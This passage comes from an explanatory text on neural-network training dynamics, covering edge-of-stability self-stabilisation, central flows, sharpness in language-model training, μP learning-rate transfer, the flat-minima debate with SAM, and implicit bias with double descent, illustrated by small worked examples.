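A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss varies with the weights. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that this variation stops training from diverging.

In a valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other, let x be the distance from the centre line and z the position along it, and let the loss be ½S(z)x², where S(z) is the sharpness. The slope along the valley is then ½S′(z)x². Because x is squared, this slope has the same sign on both walls, so a downhill step from either wall also moves the weights towards the wide end, where S is smaller. Wider swings make this drift faster. Gradient descent therefore lowers the sharpness by bouncing between the walls, without computing it.

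Damian and colleagues turn this into two equations. Let x now be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then, approximately,

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − βx(t)²/2).

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent pushes the sharpness up, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The equations produce a cycle:

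1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, y is positive and the swings grow.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the swings lower the sharpness faster than descent raises it.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

Ecologists use equations of the same form to model predators and prey, and the swings here correspond to the predators. In Damian and colleagues' experiments, the cycles faded after a few rounds and the swings settled at the balance point, where x² = 2α/β and the sharpness is exactly 2/η.

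The same mechanism operates in the two-weight example, where it can be shown without approximation. If e is the error w₁w₂ − 1 and D is the imbalance w₁² − w₂², each step of gradient descent multiplies D by 1 − η²e², and the sharpness at a minimum is √(D² + 4). So unless the error is very large, every swing across the valley makes the weights more balanced and leads towards flatter minima.

If descent starts at (5, 0.21) with a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the nearby minimum has a sharpness of about 25, which is over the limit. The error changes sign at each step and at first grows by half each time. After 12 steps the loss has risen from 0.001 to 8.4. But by then D has shrunk enough for the swings to die down, and descent settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. The start at (10, 0.101) was too sharp for descent to settle this way.

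A sharpness of 12.8 is well below the limit of 20, whereas deep networks end up right at their limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this gap is common in matrix factorisation, which includes the two-weight example. The paper constructs a different simple function on which descent does stop just below 2/η, and proves why. The two-weight example lacks the steady upward push on sharpness. Very small steps leave D unchanged, so nothing raises the sharpness again once the swings have lowered it.

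Damian and colleagues tested the equations on a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer that classified sentences. The predictions closely followed the rise and fall of the loss and the sharpness. Some other runs, especially with logistic loss, needed a more general version of the equations. The theory also assumes that only one direction has reached the limit. In practice, several directions usually reach it, one after another, and training then becomes much more erratic.

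The theory also does not explain why α is positive, that is, why descent in neural networks increases the sharpness. Damian and colleagues assume it, and progressive sharpening still has no accepted explanation.

### The average path

When the weights oscillate along several directions at once, their motion can be chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) models the average path of the weights instead of each oscillation.

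Suppose the weights are at w + xu, where w is their average position, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w),

where S is the sharpness. The middle term produces the swings, and it averages out because x is positive as often as negative. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the average path follows

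dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)).

This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness, which Cohen and colleagues call a central flow. While the sharpness is below 2/η, there are no swings, so σ² is zero and only gradient flow remains. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² must have the value that stops it from rising further, which is 2α/β, the balance point that Damian and colleagues had found. If several directions are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ².

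This explains why a loss curve can be bumpy. The loss never rises along the central flow. The measured loss is higher because the actual weights are on the walls of the valley, while their average stays near the floor. The learning rate sets the speed along the path and also limits how sharp the landscape can become, which changes the path itself.

Cohen and colleagues compared their central flows with real training on six architectures, including a ResNet, Transformers for images and for sequences, and Mamba, a newer sequence model, using small networks and datasets. In one run with an image Transformer, the weights stayed close to the central flow but moved farther and farther from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the average size of the swings in three directions at once, although the individual swings looked random. It was less accurate at large learning rates and after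 big spikes in the loss, and somewhat more accurate with squared error than with cross-entropy. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is the match between the predicted and observed curves.

They did the same for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and for a simplified version that uses one step size for all the weights. Both divide the learning rate by a running average of recent gradient sizes. People often say that such optimizers adapt to the landscape, but it was unclear which property they adapt to. They found that the simplified version adapts to the sharpness, S. When the swings grow, the gradients get larger, which reduces the step size and shrinks the swings. This keeps the step size around 2/S, the largest stable step size at the current position, even though the optimizer never computes S.

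The chosen learning rate then affects only the strength of the sharpness penalty. Removing this penalty from the flow made training faster at first but slower in the long run, because the weights moved into sharper regions where only short steps are stable. Full RMSProp, which has a separate step size for each weight, involves more complicated mathematics, but removing the penalty slowed its training too. The flow for RMSProp was slightly less accurate than the one for gradient descent.

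No central flow has yet been derived for SGD or for Adam with momentum, which are closer to what engineers use. A central flow also predicts training only in a limited sense. Computing it requires the gradient of the actual loss at every point along the path, plus third derivatives in the sharpest directions, so it cannot show in advance where training will end. It also takes far more computation than training the network, which is why Cohen and colleagues used small networks.

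### Curvature in language models

Language-model training usually starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. In a popular schedule called warmup-stable-decay, the learning rate then stays constant for most of the run and drops at the end. The loss often looks disappointingly high during the constant phase and falls quickly once the learning rate drops.

Wen and colleagues, in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024), explain this with a landscape shaped like a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downstream. Noise from the random batches keeps the weights bouncing around above the river. For small learning rates, the distance travelled downstream is roughly proportional to the learning rate η times the number of steps, so a high rate makes fast progress along the river, but it also keeps the weights high up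 the sides. In a direction with curvature h and gradient noise of variance s², the bouncing adds about ηs²/4 to the average loss, regardless of h, as long as ηh is small. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes about nine tenths of this extra loss, which reveals the progress already made along the river.

Ideas like these were hard to check on large models, because computing the sharpness can take hundreds of passes through the network. Most studies stayed at around 10 million weights. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) use a measure that needs less computation. They search along the direction of the optimizer's next move for the shortest step that would raise the loss. If that step has length η_c, the "critical sharpness" is 2/η_c. The search usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

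They applied it to published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, which its developers trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on 50 billion more from a curated mix. The critical sharpness fell rapidly at the start and then rose for the rest of both stages. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of that size. OLMo-2's learning rate decreased for almost the whole run, which raised the limit, so sharpness would be expected to rise if training stayed at the edge of stability. This test is weaker than the ones on small networks because it compares only the trend in sharpness, not its value, with what was expected.

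The measure also differs from true sharpness. It depends on the direction of the next step, and in a small network trained on all its data at once, it stayed almost flat early on while the true sharpness was already rising. In smaller language models, where Kalra and colleagues could compute both, the two followed similar trends. The curvature fell during warmup, stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate dropped. (For Adam, the relevant sharpness takes the optimizer's rescaling of each weight into account, and with a typical momentum setting of 0.9 the limit is about 19 times higher than 2/η.)

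A general model trained further on mathematics can lose some of its other abilities, so engineers mix in some of the original web text. Kalra and colleagues then used the method to choose how much to include. They measured how long a training step on each mixture could be before it raised the loss on web text or on several other tasks. The mixture that allowed the longest step overall contained about 70% web text. When they trained OLMo-2 on different mixtures for a billion tokens each, about 60% web text gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge. The two figures are fairly close given how little compute the measurement takes, but this is a single case.

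In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that language models moved from sharp regions to flat ones during training, which seems at first to contradict progressive sharpening. Their models had mainly 93 million or 170 million weights. The sharpness was extremely high just after the first update and then fell steeply. When they cut the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled for a while, and higher learning rates made the spikes worse. They concluded that the learning rate must stay low until the sharpness has fallen, and that a higher peak learning rate needs a longer warmup. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak over an eightfold range, but stopped growing when they doubled the peak once more.

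The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, curvature falls steeply early in training, and what it does later depends on the learning rate schedule. Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant after warmup and curvature didn't rise, which was also the case in Kalra and colleagues' small models under a constant rate.

The cause of the early fall is less clear. Zhou and colleagues treat it as something that has to happen before the learning rate can be raised. Damian and colleagues suggest instead that the warmup itself may lower the sharpness, since each small increase in the learning rate sets off a mild round of self-stabilisation. Zhou and colleagues measured the fall in runs whose learning rate reached its peak within 16 steps, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

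Zhou and colleagues argue that, later in training, the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size matters most. The extra loss in the river valley formula also depends on this ratio, because the noise variance s² is inversely proportional to the batch size. They tested this by reducing the ratio by a factor of 16 in three ways: dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the learning rate by 4 and multiplying the batch size by 4. All three gave almost the same loss curve. Dividing the learning rate by 4 alone, which reduces the ratio only by a factor of 4, gave a clearly different curve.

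This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them late in the run. A run that went from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens per batch used about a quarter as much data as one that used the large batches throughout, and reached nearly the same loss. The theory behind this schedule assumes infinitely small steps near a minimum, and Zhou and colleagues say the theory cannot explain everything they saw. For instance, they don't know why runs that enlarged their batches at different times ended up on the same loss curve.

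### Carrying a step size from small models to large ones

A company cannot afford to train its largest model dozens of times to find the best learning rate. It would rather find it on a small model and reuse it, but in an ordinary network the best rate changes with the width, the number of neurons per layer. The clearest practical gain from this area of theory is μP (maximal update parametrisation), a set of rules that Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced. Under these rules, the best rate stays about the same as the network gets wider.

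A learning rate that works well in a narrow network can make a wider one diverge. For example, a network with one input x, m hidden neurons and no nonlinear function outputs the sum of aᵢbᵢx. Suppose each input weight bᵢ starts at 1 or −1, each output weight aᵢ starts at 1/m or −1/m, and the network is trained on x = 1 with half the squared error. If all the weights share one learning rate, the sharpness near a perfect fit is the sum of all the squared weights, which is about m. The largest stable learning rate is then about 2/m, which is 0.02 with 100 neurons and 0.0002 with 10,000.

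Lowering the rate for the wide network prevents this, but then the hidden neurons hardly change. If the output is off by e, a step at a rate of 0.0002 changes each input weight by only about 0.00000002e. The same happens in the extremely wide networks of the previous section, which keep their random features.

The remedy is to use a rate of ηm for the input weights and η/m for the output weights. One step then changes every input weight by about ηe and the output by about 2ηe, regardless of m. With η = 0.1, the error shrinks by about a fifth per step whether the network has 100 neurons or 10,000, and the hidden neurons learn equally fast in both. The full rules extend this to deep networks and to optimizers such as Adam. They deal with width, so changes in depth, batch size or training length can still shift the best rate.

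Simon and colleagues cite the transfer of such settings from small models to large ones as one way theory already helps engineers. Sceptics object that people could have found these rules by trial and error or with a simple toy model, and that engineers who build large language models have had little use for the rest of the academic theory. The calculation above partly supports this objection, since it uses a toy model and takes only a few lines. But trial and error would have to find the right scaling for each type of layer separately, and the calculation also explains why a single rate for all layers fails. The rules come from working out how far each layer moves in one step rather than from measurements of the landscape, and engineers can use them without measuring the curvature of a real network.

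The calculation also never used the desired answer. It gives the same step size whether the network has to learn to double its input or to reverse its sign, and a rule that works for every task cannot depend on such differences. The 2/η rule doesn't depend on them either. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues in 2021, a Transformer learning to predict text and a deep linear network fitting random data both ended up with a sharpness of about 2/η. The learning rate alone was enough to predict that number for both, but the number doesn't show which network had learned anything about language. Whether low sharpness goes along with better performance on new data is a separate and much-disputed question.

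## Flat minima and performance on new data

According to the flat-minima hypothesis, a network at a flat minimum will do better on new data than one at a sharp minimum with the same training loss. Two arguments support it, one about the precision the weights need and the other about how the landscape shifts when the data change.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) made the first argument in *Flat Minima*. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights where the error stays about the same. Weights in such a region can be described with low precision. Each bit used to describe a weight halves the range of values it could have, and the weight needs enough bits to narrow that range to the interval it tolerates. If the range runs from −16 to 16, a weight that tolerates an error of 1 in either direction needs about four bits, and one that tolerates an error of 1/64 needs about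 ten. A network that takes fewer bits to describe is simpler in this sense, and has less room to store the chance details of its training data.

One test of training for flat minima used 200 noisy data points. Because of the noise, even the best possible classifier would misclassify 9.27% of new points. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points higher than that, while ten networks trained to seek flat minima were at most 0.25 points higher. The method also switched off all but one of the hidden neurons, so it found simpler networks as well as flatter minima.

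The second argument treats the loss landscape on new data as the training landscape moved slightly sideways. If a valley has curvature S and moves by a distance d, weights that were at the bottom are now ½Sd² above it. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 when S is 2 and by 0.5 when S is 100. The comparison assumes that sharp and flat valleys move equally far.

### Large and small batches

The hypothesis became popular after *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) linked it to a practical problem. Engineers can split a large batch across many processors, but networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images or speech, comparing batches of 256 examples with batches containing a tenth of the training data. They ran each version five times, training until the loss stopped improving.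 Training accuracy averaged at least 98% in every case, but all six networks had lower test accuracy when trained with large batches, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. The large-batch minima were between about 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch minima. The paper attributed this to the noise of small batches, which it said knocks the weights out of narrow valleys. As evidence, it reported runs that started with small batches and then switched to large ones. After enough small-batch training, these runs ended in flatter places and had better test accuracy.

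Their appendix weakens the case for a link between flatness and performance on new data. When they added rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, large-batch training did slightly worse than small-batch training on two networks and better on two others. Most of the accuracy gap had closed, but the large-batch minima were still between 3 and 54 times as sharp as the small-batch minima from the original experiment.

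Batch size also affects the number of updates. One pass through the data with batches of 5,000 has about a twentieth as many updates as a pass with batches of 256. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that attributed the gap to too few updates and eliminated it by adjusting their number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes training for more updates. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy when the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, after a warmup. Raising the learning rate this way keeps its ratio to batch size constant, which keeps the amount of noise roughly constant too. So the ImageNet result shows that large batches do not by themselves reduce accuracy, but it does not show that noise is irrelevant.

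### The rescaling objection

In the two-weight example, the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have sharpness 2 and 100 but compute the same function, so they do equally well on any new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that similarly rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make its sharpness as large as one likes without changing its function. Measuring the size of the low-loss region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition suggests, makes every minimum count as infinitely flat, because the region extends endlessly along the rescaled copies of the network and has infinite volume.

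The argument about shifting valleys fails in the two-weight example too. If the right answer for x = 1 on new data is 1.1, the new minima lie where w₁w₂ = 1.1. That curve is about 0.07 away from (1, 1) but only 0.01 away from (10, 0.1). The valley is sharper at (10, 0.1) but moves less there, and the two effects cancel, so the loss on the new data is 0.005 at both points.

Flatness could still predict performance among the networks that training finds. Dinh and colleagues built their sharp networks by hand, and training may seldom produce anything like them. As the previous section showed, long steps push the weights towards balance in the two-weight example. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large comparison from 2020 in which measures based on sharpness had the highest correlation with generalisation. But that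 comparison used small image datasets and convolutional networks without skip connections.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

A natural reply to Dinh and colleagues is to change each weight in proportion to its size. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss when no weight changes by more than a fraction ρ of its own value:

max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|θᵢ| for every weight.

In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.1, the worst change raises both weights by 10%. Their product becomes 1.21 and the loss rises to 0.022, whether the network started at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) or any other minimum.

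Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether this repaired measure predicts performance on new data. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its output scores still makes it more confident and lowers the measured sharpness without changing any of its answers. To correct for this, they also measured sharpness after normalising the scores.

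They first took 56 image Transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so if anything the flatter networks did worse. They then took 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. Sharpness did not predict which version would do best on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the flatter versions did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual images. The last models they took from outside sources were 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their error rates on one set of trick sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but the rank correlation with sharpness (which can go from −1 to 1) never exceeded 0.04.

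The hypothesis is about minima, but many of these networks had not fitted their training data perfectly. So Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 Transformers on CIFAR-10, kept those with at most 1% training error, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same kinds of altered images, flatter networks did better on new data. This pattern did not hold when they compared ResNets trained with different kinds, and for Transformers it was weak or absent even when the kinds were the same. With one definition, the correlation for Transformers was −0.68, which is strong and means that sharper networks tended to do better.

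Their explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects training settings, above all the learning rate. Higher rates lead to flatter minima and often improve the performance of a ResNet trained from random weights. Fine-tuning CLIP at a high rate, however, also damages useful features from pretraining, so flatter versions do worse on unusual images. Studies that mainly vary the learning rate and batch size of small image classifiers can therefore find a strong correlation between flatness and performance that does not hold elsewhere.

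### Training for flatness

Correlations cannot show what would happen if training sought flat regions on purpose. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed a method that does this, known as SAM. It replaces the loss at the current weights with the worst loss nearby, so training solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ].

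Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient and move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρ∇L/‖∇L‖.
2. Compute the gradient there, go back to θ, and use this second gradient for an ordinary descent step.

Each SAM update needs two gradients, which doubles the computation. For a fair comparison, Foret and colleagues also trained SGD for twice as many passes through the data and reported the better of its two results. SAM still had lower error in all their tests on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On one large network, it cut the error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

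These gains do not show that flatness is the reason. Foret and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst nearby training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. But the exact form of that term depends on details of the proof, so they replaced it with a standard penalty on large weights. Two findings are also odd if SAM works by flattening the whole training loss. In an early test, including terms that the two-step update leaves out made the results worse, even though the update then followed the objective more closely. SAM also worked better when each processor computed its own uphill step from its share of the batch.

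The two-weight example shows that flattening alone need not improve performance on new data. Plain gradient descent with very small steps leaves the imbalance w₁² − w₂² unchanged, while near a minimum SAM shrinks it by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per update. If both weights are positive, SAM therefore drifts towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum it can reach. But the minima along the way all compute the same function, so they make the same predictions on new data.

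Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a task for which they could work out what the flattest perfect fits look like. In their experiments, each input was a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the first two. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Sharpness here means the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, which in theory SAM reduces when each batch is a single example.

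| Network | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer without biases | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden layer with biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

With biases, a network can memorise the training data at a flat minimum. One of the flattest perfect fits has a separate neuron for each training example that responds only to that example, so the network outputs 0 for every new input. Another perfect fit, exactly as flat, uses four neurons and gets every input right. The two can be equally flat because, at a perfect fit, the sum of the eigenvalues depends only on how sensitive the outputs for the training examples are to the weights, not on what the network does with other inputs. In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights,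 and did much worse on new inputs.

The third network also rescales the activity of its hidden layer to a fixed length, a simplified form of the layer normalisation common in Transformers. SAM got almost every new input right, but flatness cannot explain why, because a memorising network is again among the flattest fits. Wen and colleagues do not know what does explain it. One candidate is SAM's tendency towards low-rank solutions, which vary in fewer independent directions. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) mentions this tendency. These are small networks on an artificial task, so the results disprove a general rule but do not show how often it fails in practice.

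### The flattest points of all

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training reaches the lowest possible sharpness. At every training step, their method repeatedly doubles or halves the learning rate to find the largest update that keeps the loss under control while letting it rise occasionally. They trained several kinds of image classifier, each on 5,000 images, mostly with squared error.

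In many runs, the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and stayed there. They proved that it cannot go lower if the last layer has biases. The loss averages the squared errors over K outputs, and each output has its own bias, so the curvature along each bias is always 2/K, or 0.2 for ten classes, whatever the other weights are.

Runs that hit this sharpness floor early, such as within 100 steps, did no better than random guessing. The gradients for their hidden layers had almost vanished, so those layers could no longer learn useful features. In at least one layer, over 95% of the neurons output roughly zero, though the share was also very high in successful runs. The points these failed runs reached are saddle points. Keeping the learning rate below K held the sharpness slightly above the floor and prevented these failures.

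*When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where three of the researchers are members, adds that the result does not make flatness unimportant. That is fair, because the failed runs never fitted their training data, whereas the original hypothesis compares networks with the same training loss. But the result counts against simply steering training towards the flattest region it can reach.

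### Tests on language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which are trained on the same images many times. A language model that sees most of its text only once has less opportunity to memorise it, so its training loss should be close to its loss on new text, leaving a smaller gap for flatness to reduce.

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that SAM harmed language model pretraining. It typically gave a higher loss on held-out text than AdamW, a standard version of Adam, even though each SAM step takes more computation. They traced this to the two ways training can reduce sharpness. It can make the network's outputs change less abruptly as its weights change, or it can move the output scores to values where the loss is less sensitive to them.

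A model can easily take the second route, through its scores, by becoming overconfident. If it chooses between two words and gives one of them probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that word's score is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, whether or not the word is right. The two routes contributed about equally in image models, but the route through the scores dominated in language models. Singh and colleagues then changed SAM so that its uphill step affects only the first route. This version did better than AdamW over the same number of steps, including in models with over a billion weights, though each step still takes as much computation as a step of ordinary SAM.

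Flatness is more clearly useful when the weights will change after pretraining, because a given change raises the loss on the original text less in a flat region. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights in three ways that should lead to flatter regions: with SAM, with a higher peak learning rate, or with a shorter final drop in the learning rate. All three reduced forgetting. They also fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on computer code until the models did equally well on it. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1 in models pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 in those pretrained with AdamW.

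They also used SAM on an OLMo-2 model with about a billion weights, but only for a final 50 billion tokens. This reduced the drop in performance on standard tests by 31% after training on mathematics, and by 40% after rounding the weights to four bits. The rounding result fits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea that weights at a flat minimum need less precision.

But these flatter models were no better before anyone changed their weights. In the smaller experiments, SAM's pretraining loss was similar to or higher than AdamW's, and different learning rates gave the lowest pretraining loss and the least forgetting. Zhou and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones. The benefit Watts and colleagues measured is robustness to changes in the weights, which is different from performance on new data with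 the weights fixed.

### What flatness may stand in for

Flatness may help only when it reflects some property of the function that the network has learned, which would explain these results. Smoothness is a good candidate, because the first layer multiplies its weights by the inputs, so changing an input slightly is much like changing those weights slightly. In the two-weight example, the output w₁w₂x changes at a rate of w₁w₂ as x changes. At x = 1, this equals w₁ times the rate at which the output changes with w₁. If a network's weights are of moderate size, low sensitivity to the weights therefore means low sensitivity to the inputs, and small differences between old and new data will not change the output much.

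The condition on size matters because at (10, 0.1) the output's sensitivity to w₁ is only 0.1, but its sensitivity to x is still 1, since w₁ is 10. Similarly, the memorising network that Wen and colleagues constructed has enormous first-layer weights, so its output jumps from 0 to the right answer very close to each training example, even though the landscape around its weights is flat. This network would be extremely sharp if changes to the weights were measured relative to their size. But relative measures also failed to predict the performance of modern networks on new data.

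Andriushchenko and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any single definition of sharpness will suit every task. They studied a model that adds up its input features, each multiplied by a coefficient that is the product of two weights, like many copies of the two-weight example side by side. With suitable scaling, sharpness averaged over random changes equals the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, while sharpness for the worst change equals the largest of those sizes. The two measures can therefore rank solutions differently, since the coefficients (1, 0) have a smaller sum than (⅔, ⅔) but a larger maximum. The average measure is the better guide when only a few features matter for the task, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter about equally. When only a tenth of the features mattered, the average measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the loss on new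 data.

Which kind of flatness helps therefore depends on the data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise treats sharpness as dependent on the function being learned, and reports that methods meant to improve generalisation, including SAM, often lead to sharper minima and can still help. This view fits the evidence better than the original hypothesis, but it predicts less, because it leaves open which functions are likely to be right on new data and why training should favour them over the many others that fit the same examples.

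## How training selects one of many perfect fits

### Fitting random labels

Networks that classify new images well can also fit random labels perfectly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard classifiers on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using either the true labels or random ones. One of them, a small Inception convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights, got every training image right in both cases. It got 86% of the test images right after training on the true labels, but only 9.8% after training on random ones, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give.

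Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate or any other setting for the random labels, and training slowed only by a small factor. On ImageNet, a network reached 95% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Both Inception runs used the same architecture and SGD and reached zero training error, but only the network trained on the true labels generalised. Zero training error therefore cannot explain generalisation, and neither can the architecture or SGD alone.

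Older theory relied on models being unable to fit arbitrary data. If a model can compute only a limited range of functions, and one of them fits thousands of real labels, the fit is unlikely to be an accident. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this reasoning fails for deep networks. If training kept the network within a small class of simple functions, it should have had a high training error on random labels, but it did not.

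The textbook remedy for a model that can fit anything is regularisation, which discourages complicated fits during training. Two common kinds are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. Together they raised Inception's test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. The architecture mattered far more. A fully connected network of similar size also fitted the true labels perfectly without regularisation, but got only 52% of the test images right.

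### A bad perfect fit to the right labels

Even with the correct labels, SGD can end at a perfect fit that generalises badly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, prepared a bad starting point in three steps:

1. Make several copies of every training image and blank out a random set of pixels in each copy.
2. Give every copy a random label.
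3. Train the network with plain SGD until it has memorised these labels.

They then trained on the original images with the correct labels, starting from the resulting weights. A ResNet with 18 layers reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, as it did from an ordinary random start, but its test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from the random start. The weights also moved by only about 20% of their overall size, compared with about 95% from the random start. Plain SGD apparently changed the memorising network only enough to fit the correct labels.

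Weight decay and data augmentation together almost removed the damage, giving 94.2% from the bad start and 94.7% from the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation matters more than researchers had thought. But momentum alone also nearly closed the gap, giving 89.0% and 89.2%, and momentum doesn't penalise complicated models. Perhaps anything that moves the weights far enough from a bad start will remove most of the damage. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels first can either help or hurt later training on fresh images, depending on the settings.

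The ResNet therefore has perfect fits to the same data with test accuracies of 56% and 85%, and ordinary training reliably finds the better kind. One explanation is that the optimizer steers training toward good fits, and another is that good fits take up more of the weight space.

### How gradient descent picks the smallest solution

The optimizer's role in selecting among perfect fits is clearest in a linear model with two weights and one training example. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the example has inputs (1, 2), and the right answer is 5. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is a perfect fit, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

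With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (e, 2e), where e = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 is the error. Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), they can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits perfectly is (1, 2) itself. Every perfect fit has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1), with squared length 5 + 5s², so gradient descent finds the shortest one. Nothing in the loss favors small weights, so this result comes from the training procedure. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias.

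This bias depends on the starting point. From (4, −2), gradient descent ends at (5, 0), because no step can change the part of the weights that points along (2, −1). Something similar may have happened in the ResNet that had first memorised random labels. In the linear model, a small weight decay shrinks the part along (2, −1) at every step, so the weights end up close to (1, 2) from any starting point.

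Which perfect fit training selects also depends on the architecture. Suppose each coefficient is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight example of the first section, and all four weights start at 0.01. Each coefficient now grows at a rate proportional to its own size as well as to its input, so the one with the larger input grows much faster. With very small steps, training ends with coefficients of about 0.016 and 2.49. This is close to (0, 2.5), the perfect fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. The same optimizer fits both this model and the plain linear model perfectly to the training example, but for a new input (1, 0), the linear model predicts 1 and the product model predicts 0.016.

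Theorists have proved similar results for other simple models. In 2018 Soudry and colleagues showed that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Deep networks are much harder to analyse. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes theoretical understanding of generalisation as limited.

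### Double descent

A preference for small solutions helps explain why enlarging a model can improve it even after it fits the training data perfectly. In the textbook picture, error on new data falls as a model grows, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again as the model grows further. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) notes that double descent also happens in kernel methods and Gaussian processes, two older families of models.

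A linear model with one mislabelled training example shows the fall after the peak. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but the example is labelled 1.

- If the model has one input, and that input is 0.1 in the example, the only perfect fit is a weight of 10. For new data in which the input is 1 or −1, the prediction is off by 10.
- If there is a second input, equal to 1 in the example, the smallest perfect fit has weights of about 0.1 and 0.99. The typical error on new data with inputs of random sign is about 1.
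- If there are 100 such extra inputs, the smallest perfect fit spreads the mistake over them, with a weight of about 0.01 each. These small contributions mostly cancel on new data, and the typical error is about 0.1.

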